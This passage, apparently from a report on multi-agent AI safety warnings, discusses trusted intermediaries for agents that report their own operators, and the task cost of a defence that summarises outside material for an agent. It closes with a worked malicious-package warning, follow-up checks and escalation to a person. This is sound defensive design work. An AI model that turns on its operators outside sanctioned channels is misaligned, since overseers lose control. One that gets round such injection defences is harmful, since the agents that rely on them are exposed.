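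Requiring senders to identify themselves can discourage lying, but it can also discourage them from reporting their own operators. Chan and colleagues note that less anonymity could hinder whistleblowing, and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the sender's identity and reveal it only when necessary. The intermediary could also confirm that two reports come from different companies without naming either. That would make reports easier to judge than the anonymous ones the existing hotlines accept, but a leak from the intermediary could expose every sender.

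Stricter security can also make agents worse at their work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this the "multi-agent security tax". *ORBIT* (2026) measured it for a defence in which one model reads outside material and gives another model only a summary. On software tasks that involved several problems, the success rate fell by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries left out useful information. A warning system that protects receivers by rewriting every message could lose details in the same way.

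### A warning about a package

A warning in the package example could combine these remedies as follows:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | Warning 417 |
| Danger | The package may steal passwords |
| Applies to | Version 2.1 on Windows |
| Observed by | Agent 7, whose identity the software has confirmed |
| Time and method | 09:10, security scan |
| Evidence | The suspicious line of code and instructions for repeating the scan |
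| Checks so far | One flagged, none passed |
| Chance that it is right | 15% |
| Required action | Do not install version 2.1 |
| Review by | 13:10 today |

Software fills in the sender, time and number, and relays pass on the whole record unchanged. Agents on Windows that have not installed version 2.1 wait. Those already running it cut off its internet access. The coordinator then orders two further checks by different tools, and neither checker sees the other's result. If all three checks are independent and equally accurate, the agents should respond as follows:

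| Results of the two further checks | Chance that the package is malicious | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.2% | Post an all-clear that quotes warning 417 |
| One passes and one flags | 26% | Keep waiting and run a more accurate test |
| Both flag | 98% | Remove version 2.1 from every project |

If the checks have not finished by 13:10, the warning stays in force, still marked as unconfirmed, and the coordinator asks a person to decide what to do.
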